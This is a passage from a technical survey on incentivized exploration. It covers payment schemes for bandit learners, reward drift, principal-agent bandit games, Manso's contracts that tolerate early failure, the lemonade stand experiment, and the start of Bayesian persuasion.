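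Suppose a restaurant guide learns only how good each meal was, and pays the diner h after a wonderful meal and l after a bad one. A wonderful meal is then worth 1 + h to the diner and a bad one l. If 1 + h is at least l, the diner does best at the restaurant with a 51 percent chance of a wonderful meal. If 1 + h is less than l, the diner does best at the one with a 49 percent chance. The new restaurant's chance is 50 percent, so no choice of h and l makes it the diner's favourite. Its advantage is that a success there will repeat itself, which the result of a single meal can't show.

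Outcome-based pay works better when the hidden choice is how hard to work. A platform might pay a service provider according to the customer's rating and learn from experience which payment schedule is most profitable. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (2026) proves that the profit lost while learning over T rounds grows in the worst case as T^(m/(m+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the number of outcome categories. Over a million rounds, the loss is on the order of 10,000 with two categories and 100,000 with a five-star scale. A finer scale allows more precise payments, but the platform takes longer to learn which ones are most profitable.

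### Free exploration through varied tastes

So far all diners have had the same tastes. Suppose instead that one diner in twenty loves the new restaurant's cuisine and gets an extra 0.4 from eating there. This diner expects 0.9 from the new restaurant and goes unprompted, even when the old one is known to be worth 0.8. If the diner's report separates the quality of the food from their love of the cuisine, everybody else learns the quality without anyone being paid to try the restaurant.

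Free exploration can be slow, though. On average, 19 other diners come before the one who explores for free, and the town loses about 0.1 in expectation on each of them. It would lose less by paying the first diner 0.3 to explore, even if we count both the payment and the 0.3 of lost reward.

Chen, Frazier and Kempe (2018) build a policy on this comparison in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users*. Each arm has several attributes, such as a restaurant's food, noise and service. Every agent weighs the attributes differently and chooses the arm with the highest weighted total under current estimates. The principal knows how these weights vary across the population, but not the weights of the agent who has just arrived. It pays for an arm only if agents have rarely chosen it and the new agent is unlikely to choose it without payment.

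Their main condition is that each arm is the true favourite of at least a share p of agents. Total payments then stay below a fixed limit however many agents arrive, and regret grows only as a power of log T. If agents have only finitely many kinds of taste, regret also stays below a fixed limit, which is impossible in an ordinary bandit problem. This works because agents who prefer an arm keep choosing it for their own benefit, which keeps everyone's information about it up to date. But the general limits contain the factor e^(2/p), about 485 million when p is 0.1. A principal who knows p can replace this factor with a much smaller one.

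Under stronger conditions the principal doesn't need to pay at all. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study agents with observable traits, where each arm's reward is a weighted sum of the traits plus noise. Each arm has its own weights, which nobody knows at the start. The key condition is *covariate diversity*, which requires that if we cut the population in two with any flat boundary through zero, the people on each side still vary in every direction. If this holds, there are two arms, and not too many agents are nearly indifferent between them, exploitation alone learns about as fast as any algorithm can.

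Diversity helps in two ways. An arm that people underestimate still looks best to somebody, so people keep choosing it. Those people also differ enough to make it possible to estimate how much each trait affects the arm's reward. If only old people chose an arm, their results would show little about how its reward depends on age.

The condition is stricter than it sounds, because it fails if even one trait is the same for everybody. If all diners value a restaurant's general quality equally, that shared preference is such a trait. A restaurant that seems generally bad after an unlucky meal can then look bad to everyone. In the two-restaurant town, only general quality matters, so diversity can't help.

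Two other papers replace natural variety with small random shifts in the agents' traits, and both assume that rewards are weighted sums of those traits. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) assumes that an adversary chooses each agent's traits and random noise then shifts them. Exploitation alone then keeps regret to about the square root of T, though this requires some initial data on every arm if each arm has its own weights. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that under similar conditions exploitation nearly matches the best algorithm for the same problem, with regret of at most about T^(1/3).

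A principal whose agents are not diverse enough can try to create diversity with payments. In *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments*, the principal draws a random shift in tastes every round and offers, for each arm, the amount by which that shift would change the arm's estimated value. An agent who responds to these offers chooses as if their tastes had shifted. Some offers are negative, so the principal must also be able to charge agents. Regret grows roughly as the square root of T, even if an adversary picks the agents.

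The paper's bound on total payments is less convincing. The proof sums the offers on each arm over all rounds, so bonuses and charges cancel. But agents choose after seeing the offers, so they collect the bonuses and avoid the charges. If two arms look equally good and the platform offers +0.1 on one and −0.1 on the other, the agent always takes the +0.1. The random shifts don't shrink over time, so a steady stream of nearly indifferent agents would make payments grow in proportion to T. A fixed cap on spending wouldn't help, because the adversary could then send only agents whose preference for one arm is too strong for the whole budget to overcome.

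### Agents who follow past averages

Posterior means require a shared prior, but visitors to a review site are more likely to compare average ratings. *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation* (Wang and Huang, 2018) therefore assumes that agents choose the arm whose past average plus payment is highest. The price formula stays the same, with averages in place of posterior means. An arm without any results has no average, so the paper assumes that the principal first gets agents to try every arm once, at a fixed cost.

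They call the expected total of all payments *compensation*. As in the restaurant trial, payments depend on how good an arm has looked, and regret depends on how good it actually is. In their example, arms 1 and 2 have true average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, but after twenty unlucky results their observed averages are 0.1 and 0.9. If the next agent chooses arm 2, the regret is 0.8 and the principal pays nothing. If the principal gets the agent to choose arm 1, there is no regret, but the payment is 0.8.

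Wang and Huang ask how much the principal must pay to keep regret low, meaning that on every problem regret grows more slowly than any power of T, the number of rounds. Lai and Robbins showed that any such algorithm must try each inferior arm about (log T)/KL times, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily that arm's results can be told apart from the best arm's. If two arms return 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, KL is 1.76, so a million rounds require about 8 trials of the worse arm. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, KL is only 0.02 and about 680 trials are needed.

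Each of these trials requires a payment if the best arm has looked good so far. Wang and Huang prove that it looks good enough, on average, when its true reward is above 0.9 and the other arms are much worse. The payment per trial is then at least a fixed fraction of the gap Δ between the arms, so total compensation must grow at least in proportion to log T. The proof covers only these examples.

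They also show that three standard algorithms need no more than logarithmic compensation. The simplest to analyse is the *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB. In round t the principal picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 log t / n),

where n is the number of times agents have chosen the arm so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The argument has three steps.

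1. The payment is never larger than the chosen arm's bonus. This arm's average plus bonus is at least as high as any other arm's average plus bonus, so it is also at least as high as any other arm's average alone.
2. The bonus shrinks as 1/√n, so the payments for an arm add up to at most √(8n log T) after n choices. UCB chooses an arm with gap Δ at most about 8(log T)/Δ² times, which limits the payments for that arm to 8(log T)/Δ.
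3. The best arm may need payments too, early on, while it looks worse than it is. But once agents have chosen it more often than any other arm, it has the smallest bonus. UCB then picks it only if its average is also the highest, and in that case agents choose it for nothing.

The total payment is at most 16(log T)/Δ for each inferior arm, plus a constant. For two arms with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a million agents, this limit is about 290, or 0.0003 per agent.

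The other two algorithms are modified versions of *ε-greedy*, which usually exploits but explores with a small and shrinking probability, and *Thompson sampling*, which randomly draws a plausible value for each arm and picks the arm with the highest. In Wang and Huang's experiments, modified Thompson sampling did better than UCB and slightly better than modified ε-greedy.

These costs are tiny compared with those on the budget frontier, where the worst-case town always has untried restaurants. Here the number of arms stays fixed while T grows, so the cost of learning about them spreads over more and more agents.

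### Payments that colour the reports

Han and colleagues noted that a discount may change how a customer rates a product, and companies' own experiments have found that customers given a coupon or discount tend to give higher ratings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift*, call this effect *reward drift*. In their model, an agent who receives a payment x reports the true reward plus an extra f(x), and neither the principal nor later agents can separate the two. The function f is unknown, but it is zero without a payment, never falls as the payment rises, and changes by at most l for each unit of payment.

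Drift can send people to the wrong arm even after the payments stop. Suppose the old restaurant has an average of 0.8 and the new one is worth 0.7. The principal pays a diner 0.3 to try the new one, and the grateful diner adds half of the payment to the rating and reports 0.85. The next diner goes to the new restaurant without being paid, gets 0.7 and reports 0.7. The new restaurant's average drops to 0.775, so later diners return to the old one. The false report did little harm because the diner it misled was unpaid and reported honestly.

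With noisy rewards, shrinking payments limit the drift. Under UCB, the payment is at most the arm's bonus, so the drift is at most l times the bonus. After n choices, the drift in the arm's average is at most 2l√(2(log t)/n), which shrinks at the same rate as the bonus, so drift acts like a wider margin of error. Regret and compensation remain logarithmic, but the main term grows by a factor of (1 + l)² in the regret bound and 1 + l in the compensation bound. If diners add half of each payment to their ratings, these factors are 2.25 and 1.5.

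The proof's weak point is its assumption that a small payment causes only a small drift. A diner who adds a full star for any coupon, however small, violates this assumption. The drift would then stay the same size as the payments shrank, and the proof would fail.

Two later papers keep this model of drift and make the learning problem harder. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, let the arms' average rewards change, as when a snow boot becomes worth more to a shop in winter. The changes are either sudden, at a few unknown moments, or gradual, with a limit on the total change. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, allow infinitely many arms, described by d features, and assume that similar arms have similar rewards. The principal runs UCB on a grid of points in the feature space. The table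 omits logarithmic factors in every row but the first.

| Setting | Principal's method | Regret | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards, finitely many arms | UCB, ε-greedy or Thompson sampling | log T | log T |
| Sudden changes | UCB that discounts old results | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Sudden changes | UCB on a window of recent results | T^(1/2) | T^(1/4) |
| Gradual changes | UCB in batches | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
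| Gradual changes | ε-greedy or Thompson sampling in batches | T^(2/3) | T^(1/3) |
| Infinitely many arms, d features | UCB on a grid | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) |

When rewards change, an arm that was bad last month may be good now, so the principal can never stop testing. For T = 1 million rounds with sudden changes, T^(1/2) is 1,000 and T^(1/4) is about 32. But the compensation bounds also grow with the number of changes. For the window method, the bound is about 56 times larger with ten changes than with one.

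With infinitely many arms, a coarse grid may miss the best arm and a fine grid has too many points to test. Even with the best compromise, regret rises steeply with the number of features, d. Over a million rounds, where the largest possible regret is a million, the rate is about 10,000 for one feature, 32,000 for two and 316,000 for ten. Agents' own characteristics count as features too, so the rate also rises with each characteristic a platform uses to personalize its offers.

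### Learning the price itself

In all these models the principal can calculate the price of a trial, or at least knows how prices vary. Newer work on *principal-agent bandit games* assumes the principal doesn't know what the agent wants. In the simplest version, from *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024), the agent knows exactly what each arm is worth to them, but the principal doesn't. The principal also has to learn about the separate reward it gets from each choice.

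The principal first finds each arm's price by *binary search*, halving the range of possible prices with every offer. If the true price is 0.3, the agent accepts 0.5, refuses 0.25, accepts 0.375, accepts 0.3125, and so on. If there are a million rounds in total, twenty offers per arm are enough to find the price to within a millionth, so ten arms need only 200 rounds of searching. The principal then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, treating its own reward minus the price as each arm's reward. Its total regret is nearly as low as if it had known the prices from the start.

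Binary search works only if the principal can tolerate refusals. In Kannan, Kearns and colleagues' *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017), a regulator wants lenders or landlords never to favour a worse applicant over a better one. If the regulator knows everything the agents know, the cost of keeping all T rounds fair grows roughly as the square root of T. If it sees only whom they choose and there are three or more applicants, the cost is proportional to T, because an offer that is too low leaves the agent free to choose unfairly and the regulator has to keep offering 1, the largest possible reward. Allowing a limited number of unfair rounds, independent of T, brings the cost back to about the square root of T.

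The price may also move during the search. Liu and Ratliff (2024), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, study an agent who is still learning and follows past averages that the principal can't see. Each accepted offer gives the agent a new result, which changes the price. The average of an arm with many results barely moves, so the principal sometimes pays for arms it knows are bad, to keep their prices stable for later searches. Regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, T. If the agent also explores arbitrarily now and then, the bound rises to T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while T^(11/12), the earlier bound for a similar but simpler agent, is about 316,000.

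Learning can be impossible when agents are of several unknown types. Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*, give an example with two types of agent and three arms, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the principal. Four agents in ten prefer the worthless arm to the best one, and six in ten prefer the middle arm to the best one, both by the same amount Δ, which is between 0.7 and 0.71.

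If the principal offers exactly Δ for the best arm, the first type switches to it and the second type stays with the middle arm, for which the principal pays nothing. The principal then earns at least 0.416 per round. If the offer is slightly too low, the first type chooses the worthless arm and the principal earns 0.3. If it is slightly too high, both types take the payment and the principal earns at most 0.3. Searching brings the offer ever closer to Δ, but a close offer still earns at most 0.3 per round, so regret grows in proportion to T.

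The example depends on how the agents break ties and on both types switching at exactly the same price. If each type's choices change gradually with the payment, regret grows only as T^(2/3). If the principal also knows how each type responds, it grows roughly as the square root of T. Real shoppers probably respond gradually, at least as a group.

In other recent work, the principal estimates preferences while steering a group of agents. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), a planner publishes a rule of rewards and penalties, infers the agents' private costs from how they respond, and adjusts the rule. The planner's average loss, compared with a planner who knows those costs, shrinks toward zero. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) applies the same kind of learning to agents who choose from a continuous range of actions.

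The principal could also ask agents what they want. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), the principal asks the same agent to report their private type in every round. The principal sees neither how the agent values outcomes nor the rewards the agent receives. The agent may lie to get a better deal, so the principal has to set terms that make honest reporting the agent's best choice in each round.

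## Paying one learner who stays

In the models so far, whoever tries the new restaurant leaves town, and later diners benefit from what that person learned. If the same person eats out every evening, the person paid to try the restaurant also benefits from the information. The amount the principal must pay then depends on how far ahead that person looks.

### A short-sighted diner who comes back

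Suppose the old restaurant is worth 0.8, nobody has tried the new one, and one myopic diner eats out every evening. The principal pays 0.3 for the first visit to the new restaurant, as before. There is an even chance that the meal is worth 1, in which case the diner returns every evening without further payment. If it is worth 0, the diner goes back to the old place.

The principal is paying somebody who stands to gain from the trial anyway, and a diner who put some weight on the future would ask for less than 0.3. If the diner's own discount factor is d, the price falls by the value of the better meals later on, 0.1 × d/(1 − d). The price is 0.2 at d = 0.5 and zero at d = 0.75. (This assumes that the diner doesn't hold out for a better offer.)

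Chen, Kung and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents*, study a principal who wants a returning agent to choose a particular action, as a teacher wants a student to check answers. In each round, the agent picks the action whose believed value plus payment is highest, then updates its belief about only the chosen action. It may use any update rule, but it ignores how its current choice affects later offers. The principal sees only the agent's choices.

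In their simplest example, the agent values the target action at 2 and a rival at 3, and whichever the agent tries first turns out to be worth 10. A principal who can pay up to 2 per round can keep the agent on the target action for ever by paying in the first round. If the principal waits, the agent tries the rival and never switches. The two restaurants are similar before anybody has tried either. The price of a trial can jump from 0.06 to 0.3 after one evening, so a guide that can spend 0.1 per evening has to pay at once or risk never being able to afford one.

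When the principal has a fixed budget per round, the best policy is to offer the whole budget for the target action, offer nothing for anything else, and wait. Even a principal who knows exactly how the agent learns cannot do better.

Paying for trials of a rival that is sure to disappoint doesn't lead the agent to the target in fewer trials. The agent will choose the target once every rival's value has fallen to the target's value plus the budget. Any rival above that threshold still looks better than the target, so the agent will try it unpaid until it falls below. Paying for these trials earlier changes their order but not how many are needed. Paying for a rival already below the threshold can do harm, because the agent may discover that it is good.

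The result requires that the agent never pick an action at random. If the agent sometimes does, a rival action that did poorly once may be tried again and become the agent's preferred choice. Chen and colleagues give an example where the principal does better by first paying for a different rival, so that the one that might become preferred spends less time out of favour.

### A fixed sum to spread over time

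With a fixed total budget, the same policy is still optimal if the principal wants the target action only once, because an offer costs nothing until the agent accepts it. The problem is much harder if the principal wants the action as often as possible. Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent prefers the rival by exactly 1. If the rival is about to improve, the principal must spend the whole budget now or the agent will never choose the target action. If the agent instead prefers the rival by 0.01 and that gap never changes, payments of 0.01 buy 100 choices, while spending the whole budget at once buys one.

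Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee any fixed share of what a fully informed principal would achieve, even if the principal randomizes and can see the agent's current values. In their proof, the rival's lead shrinks in steps, each a tiny fraction of the one before, and after any step it may become permanently too large to overcome. Since any step could be the last cheap one, the principal must spend at least 1 percent of its budget, on average, at every step to guarantee more than a tenth of the best possible result. There can be more than 100 steps, so the budget cannot cover them all.

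Partial knowledge is enough to make some progress. Suppose a familiar product is worth 1 to the agent, and a new one is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 each time it is used. The agent has sampled the new product once and judges it by its average so far. The principal has a budget of 1 and two rounds. If the agent turns down the first offer, the principal still has the whole budget, which is enough to guarantee that the agent buys the new product in the second round.

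The best first offer is 4/9, which yields 25/18, or about 1.39, expected purchases, compared with 1.375 for an offer of 1/2. The agent is less likely to accept the lower offer, but an agent who accepts it must have liked the first sample more, and the principal has more money left. The probability of a second purchase after the agent accepts is therefore 7/8, compared with 3/4 for an offer of 1/2.

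The impossibility proof relies on beliefs that can jump by any amount. Liu and Ratliff study an agent that follows past averages, which change less and less over time, so the principal can search for the current price. Whenever the agent refuses an offer, the principal repeats the last offer the agent accepted. If the agent refuses that too, the price has moved and the search ends. With a million rounds in total, each search takes at most 40 rounds, and the principal then adds a margin to cover later changes in the averages.

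### Learners who explore on their own account

Some returning agents explore without being paid, because they want the information themselves. Lai and Robbins showed that a learner with low regret has to keep trying every inferior arm now and then. In *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a principal saves money by using these trials.

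Their principal might be a company that can make only one of several products and wants the one with the highest average value across a group of test users. Users have different tastes, and each runs a bandit algorithm to find a personal favourite. The company sees every choice and every reward.

For the first half of the T rounds, the company pays nothing and collects data. In the second half, it drops products that are clearly not the best on average. In each of these rounds, it finds the remaining product whose average is most uncertain and pays the user who has tried that product least to try it again. The payment is always 1, the largest reward any product can give.

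Forward-looking users might refuse in the hope of a better offer, so the company announces in advance that anyone who refuses once will never get another offer. Accepting is then always the best choice, because the payment covers the largest possible loss this round and a user who refuses gives up all later payments.

To rule out a product whose average value is Δ below the best, the company needs from each user a number of trials proportional to

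L/(MΔ²) + (log L)/Δ²,

where M is the number of users and L is the logarithm of (number of products × T / allowed chance of error). It pays only for the trials that users haven't already made for themselves. With more users, the first term shrinks, because the company averages over all of them, while each user's free trials stay the same. The second term doesn't shrink, but over a long enough period the free trials, which grow like log T, outnumber it. With enough users and enough time, the company pays nothing.

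Shi and colleagues first simulated a hard case with two users and three products. One user valued the products at 0.89, 0.47 and 0.01, and the other at 0.01, 0.47 and 0.89, so the middle product was the best on average by 0.02. Each user soon settled on a favourite and neglected the middle product. A company that only watched picked the best product 53 percent of the time, while one that also paid the users always picked it. In simulations with 30 products, the payments shrank as the number of users grew, and they stopped above 120 users.

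The theorem doesn't explain that last result. The gaps there were about 0.005, and for gaps that small the proof requires every user to try each product more than seven million times, but the simulations lasted only 100,000 rounds. The method evidently works much better than the proof guarantees, at least on random examples. The company also pays nothing for exploration only because the users bear the losses from their own trials. The argument assumes that the users are good learners, that the company sees all their rewards, and that the company knows how long the trial period will last but the users don't.

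The users also learn only from their own results. Suppose two neighbours with the same tastes see each other's meals, and each values a meal tomorrow at 0.8 times a meal tonight. Either of them, living alone, would try the new restaurant at once, because better meals later are worth an extra 0.4, more than the 0.3 lost on the trial. But if one neighbour goes, the other gains the 0.4 without losing the 0.3, so each would rather wait. If both follow the same strategy, each goes with probability 1/16 per evening, and the first trial comes on about the eighth evening on average. Economists call this problem *strategic experimentation*. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed it in 1999 and found an incentive that works against free riding, because a player may experiment now so that good news encourages others to experiment later. In the version that Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin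 Cripps published in 2005, this incentive is missing, and the group gives up on a risky option as soon as a single player would, although together they would gain by continuing.

### An employee who plans ahead

An employer often can't see whether an employee is exploring. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an employee who succeeds or fails in each of two periods. In each period, the employee can use a known method, try a new one, or shirk. The known method has a known chance of success. The new method's chance is unknown and lower on average, but one success raises its expected chance above the known method's. Shirking takes no effort and has the lowest chance of success. The employer sees only successes and failures, and wages can't be negative.

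Suppose the owner of several restaurants hires a cook for two evenings. The familiar menu pleases customers 80 percent of the time. The new menu is equally likely to please them always or never. A cook who slacks off pleases them 30 percent of the time, and cooking either menu properly takes the cook one unit of effort.

*Exploring* here means trying the new menu on the first evening, keeping it if it succeeds, and otherwise going back to the familiar one. Over two evenings, exploring gives 1.4 expected successes and the familiar menu gives 1.6. So the owner wants the cook to explore only if a menu that works can also be used in other kitchens or on later evenings.

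Paying 2 per success is the cheapest way to get good work on the familiar menu. This doesn't get the cook to explore, and a higher rate only makes the familiar menu more attractive, because that menu produces more successes. Manso's formulas give a different contract for exploration. The table shows how likely each pair of results is and what each contract pays in total.

| First evening | Second evening | Probability with the familiar menu | Probability when exploring | Pay to keep the familiar menu | Pay to explore |
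|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 0.64 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Success | Failure | 0.16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Failure | Success | 0.16 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 |

Under the contract for exploration, a cook who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The owner pays nothing for a success on the first evening, because the familiar menu is more likely to produce one. A failure that evening earns 1.2 immediately, because exploring makes it two and a half times as likely. A large bonus for two successes couldn't get the cook to explore by itself, since the familiar menu produces two successes more often. The owner still needs that bonus, because a reward for failure would otherwise tempt the cook to slack off. With these amounts, the cook expects to earn 2.4 after the cost of effort, whether by exploring, sticking to the familiar menu,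 or slacking off on the first evening.

Manso calls exploration *radical* when an early failure is stronger evidence of it than two successes are, as here, and *moderate* when two successes are the stronger evidence. If exploration is moderate, the best contract pays for a success after a failure but not for the failure itself. It still pays nothing for an early success.

This also avoids the obstacle Han and colleagues found for a principal who sees only the result of a single meal, because a contract covering two evenings can pay for the sequence.

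The owner must commit in advance to the pay for both evenings. If the owner can only write a new contract each evening, the owner will offer just enough on the second evening to get the cook to work, so only the first evening's pay can influence the first evening's choice. Rewarding success then makes the cook prefer the familiar menu, which succeeds more often for the same effort, and rewarding failure makes the cook prefer to slack off. No series of one-evening contracts can get the cook to try the new menu in this example. In Manso's model, such contracts can work only when the new method takes sufficiently little effort compared with the known one, and even then they cost the principal more than committing in advance.

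Threatening to dismiss the cook after a failure discourages slacking, but it also makes the familiar menu a safer choice for the cook. When the second effect matters more, the owner should promise to keep the cook on after a failure, even if dismissal would then be cheaper. If the owner can judge the customers' reaction better than the cook can, the owner must also tell the cook how the first evening went, so that the cook knows whether to switch back.

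Manso argues that stock options with long vesting periods, generous severance pay ("golden parachutes") and academic tenure can serve the same purpose. Critics object that some of these practices protect managers who perform badly. Manso replies that they may be part of the best contract where innovation matters, but leaves open how much they contribute to innovation in practice. One of Manso's cases shows how hard it is to make a promise to tolerate failure believable. Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and gave the team a target failure rate of 30 percent, but in the first year only 10 percent of its experiments failed. The leader said the bank wouldn't accept the team if it had too many failures.

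The model allows only two possible results, which may make rewarding failure look better than it is. If a new method could produce a huge early success that the known method never could, the best contract might reward that success instead. If the owner could see what the cook was cooking, the owner could pay for the new menu directly and wouldn't need such a contract.

### The lemonade stand experiment

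In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory in laboratory experiments with 379 participants. In the main experiment, each person ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best strategy was to sell a very different lemonade near the school.

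Everybody got the same task, but the pay differed.

| Pay | Participants | Final location was the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 francs (laboratory currency) per round | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 47 | 80% |
| Same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
| Same, but with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 65% |

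People whose share of profits excluded the first ten rounds explored the most. In those rounds they chose a location other than the business district 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people on a fixed wage and 51 percent for people who got a share of all profits. Their stands also made the highest average profit, 111 francs per round compared with 102 and 96, although these people were paid less.

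Participants paid for late results spent as long on their decisions as those who shared all profits, and about 30 percent longer than those on a fixed wage. An ordinary theory of effort would instead predict that they slack off while their results don't count. Of those paid for late results, 82 percent kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 55 percent of the fixed-wage group. So tolerance of early failure made them willing to explore, and the later reward gave them a reason to do it systematically.

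The threat of ending the game early undid much of this, and a payment to people whose game ended early restored some of it. The evidence for the payment's effect is weaker. The table leaves out people whose game ended early, who made up 18 percent of the group without the payment and 27 percent of the group with it. When Ederer and Manso compared everybody's location just after round 10, the advantage of the payment was no longer statistically significant.

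People might also read the contract as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other participants both the contract that shared all profits and the one that shared only late profits, then assigned each person one of them by the roll of a die. Of those assigned the late-profit contract, 69 percent still ended up at the best location. The experiment doesn't show how much failure to tolerate when the old strategy might be the best, because exploring was always the right choice here. It also tested tolerance of failure rather than the outright reward for failure in Manso's radical case.

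Huang (2025) registered a trial titled *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, with a planned sample of at least 379 participants in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the trial as ongoing in March 2026.

### When to pay, and how the agent learns

Manso's contract delays rewards, but *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) finds a reason to do the opposite. In its model, an entrepreneur can think up new approaches to a problem at a cost, and an investor can offer a share of the eventual success. Both want success as soon as possible, so shirking isn't the issue. But the entrepreneur gets only part of the value of success, and so stays too long with each approach and tries too few.

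If everybody knows how hard the problem is, the investor should offer the entrepreneur the largest share at the start and lower it over time. Trying a new approach early raises the chance of success in that period and every later one, because the entrepreneur can keep working on it. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, a lack of success makes both sides more pessimistic, and the investor is willing to give up a larger share to keep the search going. Together, these effects can make the share fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, and sometimes the best contract tolerates early failure, as Manso's does.

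Manso's cook and Wu's entrepreneur both plan ahead and respond perfectly to the contract. Many real agents probably learn by trial and error which choices earn the most, and the principal may be able to exploit how they learn. For example, a diner might count payments as part of what a restaurant has been worth, which Chen and colleagues rule out, and choose whichever restaurant would have given the larger total so far. Suppose meals are worth 0.5 on average at the new restaurant and 0.8 at the old one. If the principal pays 0.4 per visit to the new restaurant for 100 evenings, the new restaurant's total ends up 10 higher than the old one's. When the payments stop, that lead shrinks by 0.3 per evening, so the diner keeps going there for another 33 evenings.

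With only two options, the principal saves nothing this way, since 40 for 133 visits is 0.3 each. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Wang, 2024) studies an agent with several possible actions who learns well enough that average regret shrinks toward zero. The best contract changes partway through, after which the agent moves down through the actions and the principal gets the results without paying for them. This can leave both sides better off than the best fixed contract. The paper also works out how much of the gain depends on knowing when the relationship will end.

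*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) shows that whether a principal can profit like this depends on the agent's learning algorithm. Against any agent with low regret, the principal can get nearly as much on average as it would from an agent who always responded perfectly. If the agent mostly follows whatever has done best on average, the principal can sometimes get much more. An agent can prevent this by keeping *swap regret* low, which means it would have gained little by switching from one action to another in every round where it chose the first. The same results hold for a principal who influences the agent with information instead of money.

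## Persuading one agent once

Until now, diners in the two-restaurant town have published their results, so the principal has known no more than they have. Suppose instead that they report their meals privately to a restaurant guide, which decides what to pass on. The first diner has eaten at the old restaurant. The guide knows whether that meal was worth 0.8 or 0.2, but the second diner doesn't. The guide wants the second diner to try the new restaurant but has no money to offer.

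If the guide publishes the report, the second diner tries the new restaurant only when the old one is bad, which happens with probability 0.4. If it publishes nothing, the second diner goes to the old restaurant, as the first did. By revealing only part of what it knows, the guide can raise the probability that the second diner tries the new restaurant to 0.8.

### The model

The standard model for this problem is *Bayesian persuasion*, from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*. They call the two parties the sender and the receiver, who correspond to the principal and the agent here. The agent's reward depends on a *state of the world*, such as the quality of the old restaurant, and both parties start with the same prior about it. Events then happen in this order:

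1. The principal chooses a rule that sets the probability of each possible message in each state.
2. The agent learns the rule.
3. Chance determines the state, and the rule produces a message.
4. The agent reads the message, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest posterior mean.

The principal can't change the agent's rewards. It also can't switch to another rule or hold back the message after learning the state. This second restriction is the *commitment* assumption.

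Because the agent knows the rule, the principal can't push beliefs in one direction only. If one message makes the agent more confident that the old restaurant is bad, some other message has to make the agent less confident. The posterior beliefs, weighted by how often each one occurs, must average to the prior. (The estimate Z in the proof for two arms was a martingale for the same reason.)

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit. The principal can produce any set of posterior beliefs that averages to the prior, by sending message s in state ω with probability

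(posterior probability of ω after s) × (overall probability of s) / (prior probability of ω).

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result.

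Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees this result puts the probability of guilt at exactly one half and convicts. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

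The beliefs average to the prior, as they must, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The formula above gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

The prosecutor can't improve on this. The judge acquits only defendants who are certainly innocent. If the investigation also cleared some guilty defendants, the prosecutor could have it implicate them instead, which would also make a finding of guilt more convincing. When the judge convicts, he is only just willing to do so. If he strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could have the investigation implicate a few more innocent defendants.

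### Solving the problem with a graph

We can find the same answer by plotting the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. An investigation with two possible results leads the judge to one of two beliefs, one on each side of the prior. If we join the points on the graph at these two beliefs with a straight line, the line's height at the prior is the prosecutor's expected payoff, because the beliefs average to the prior.

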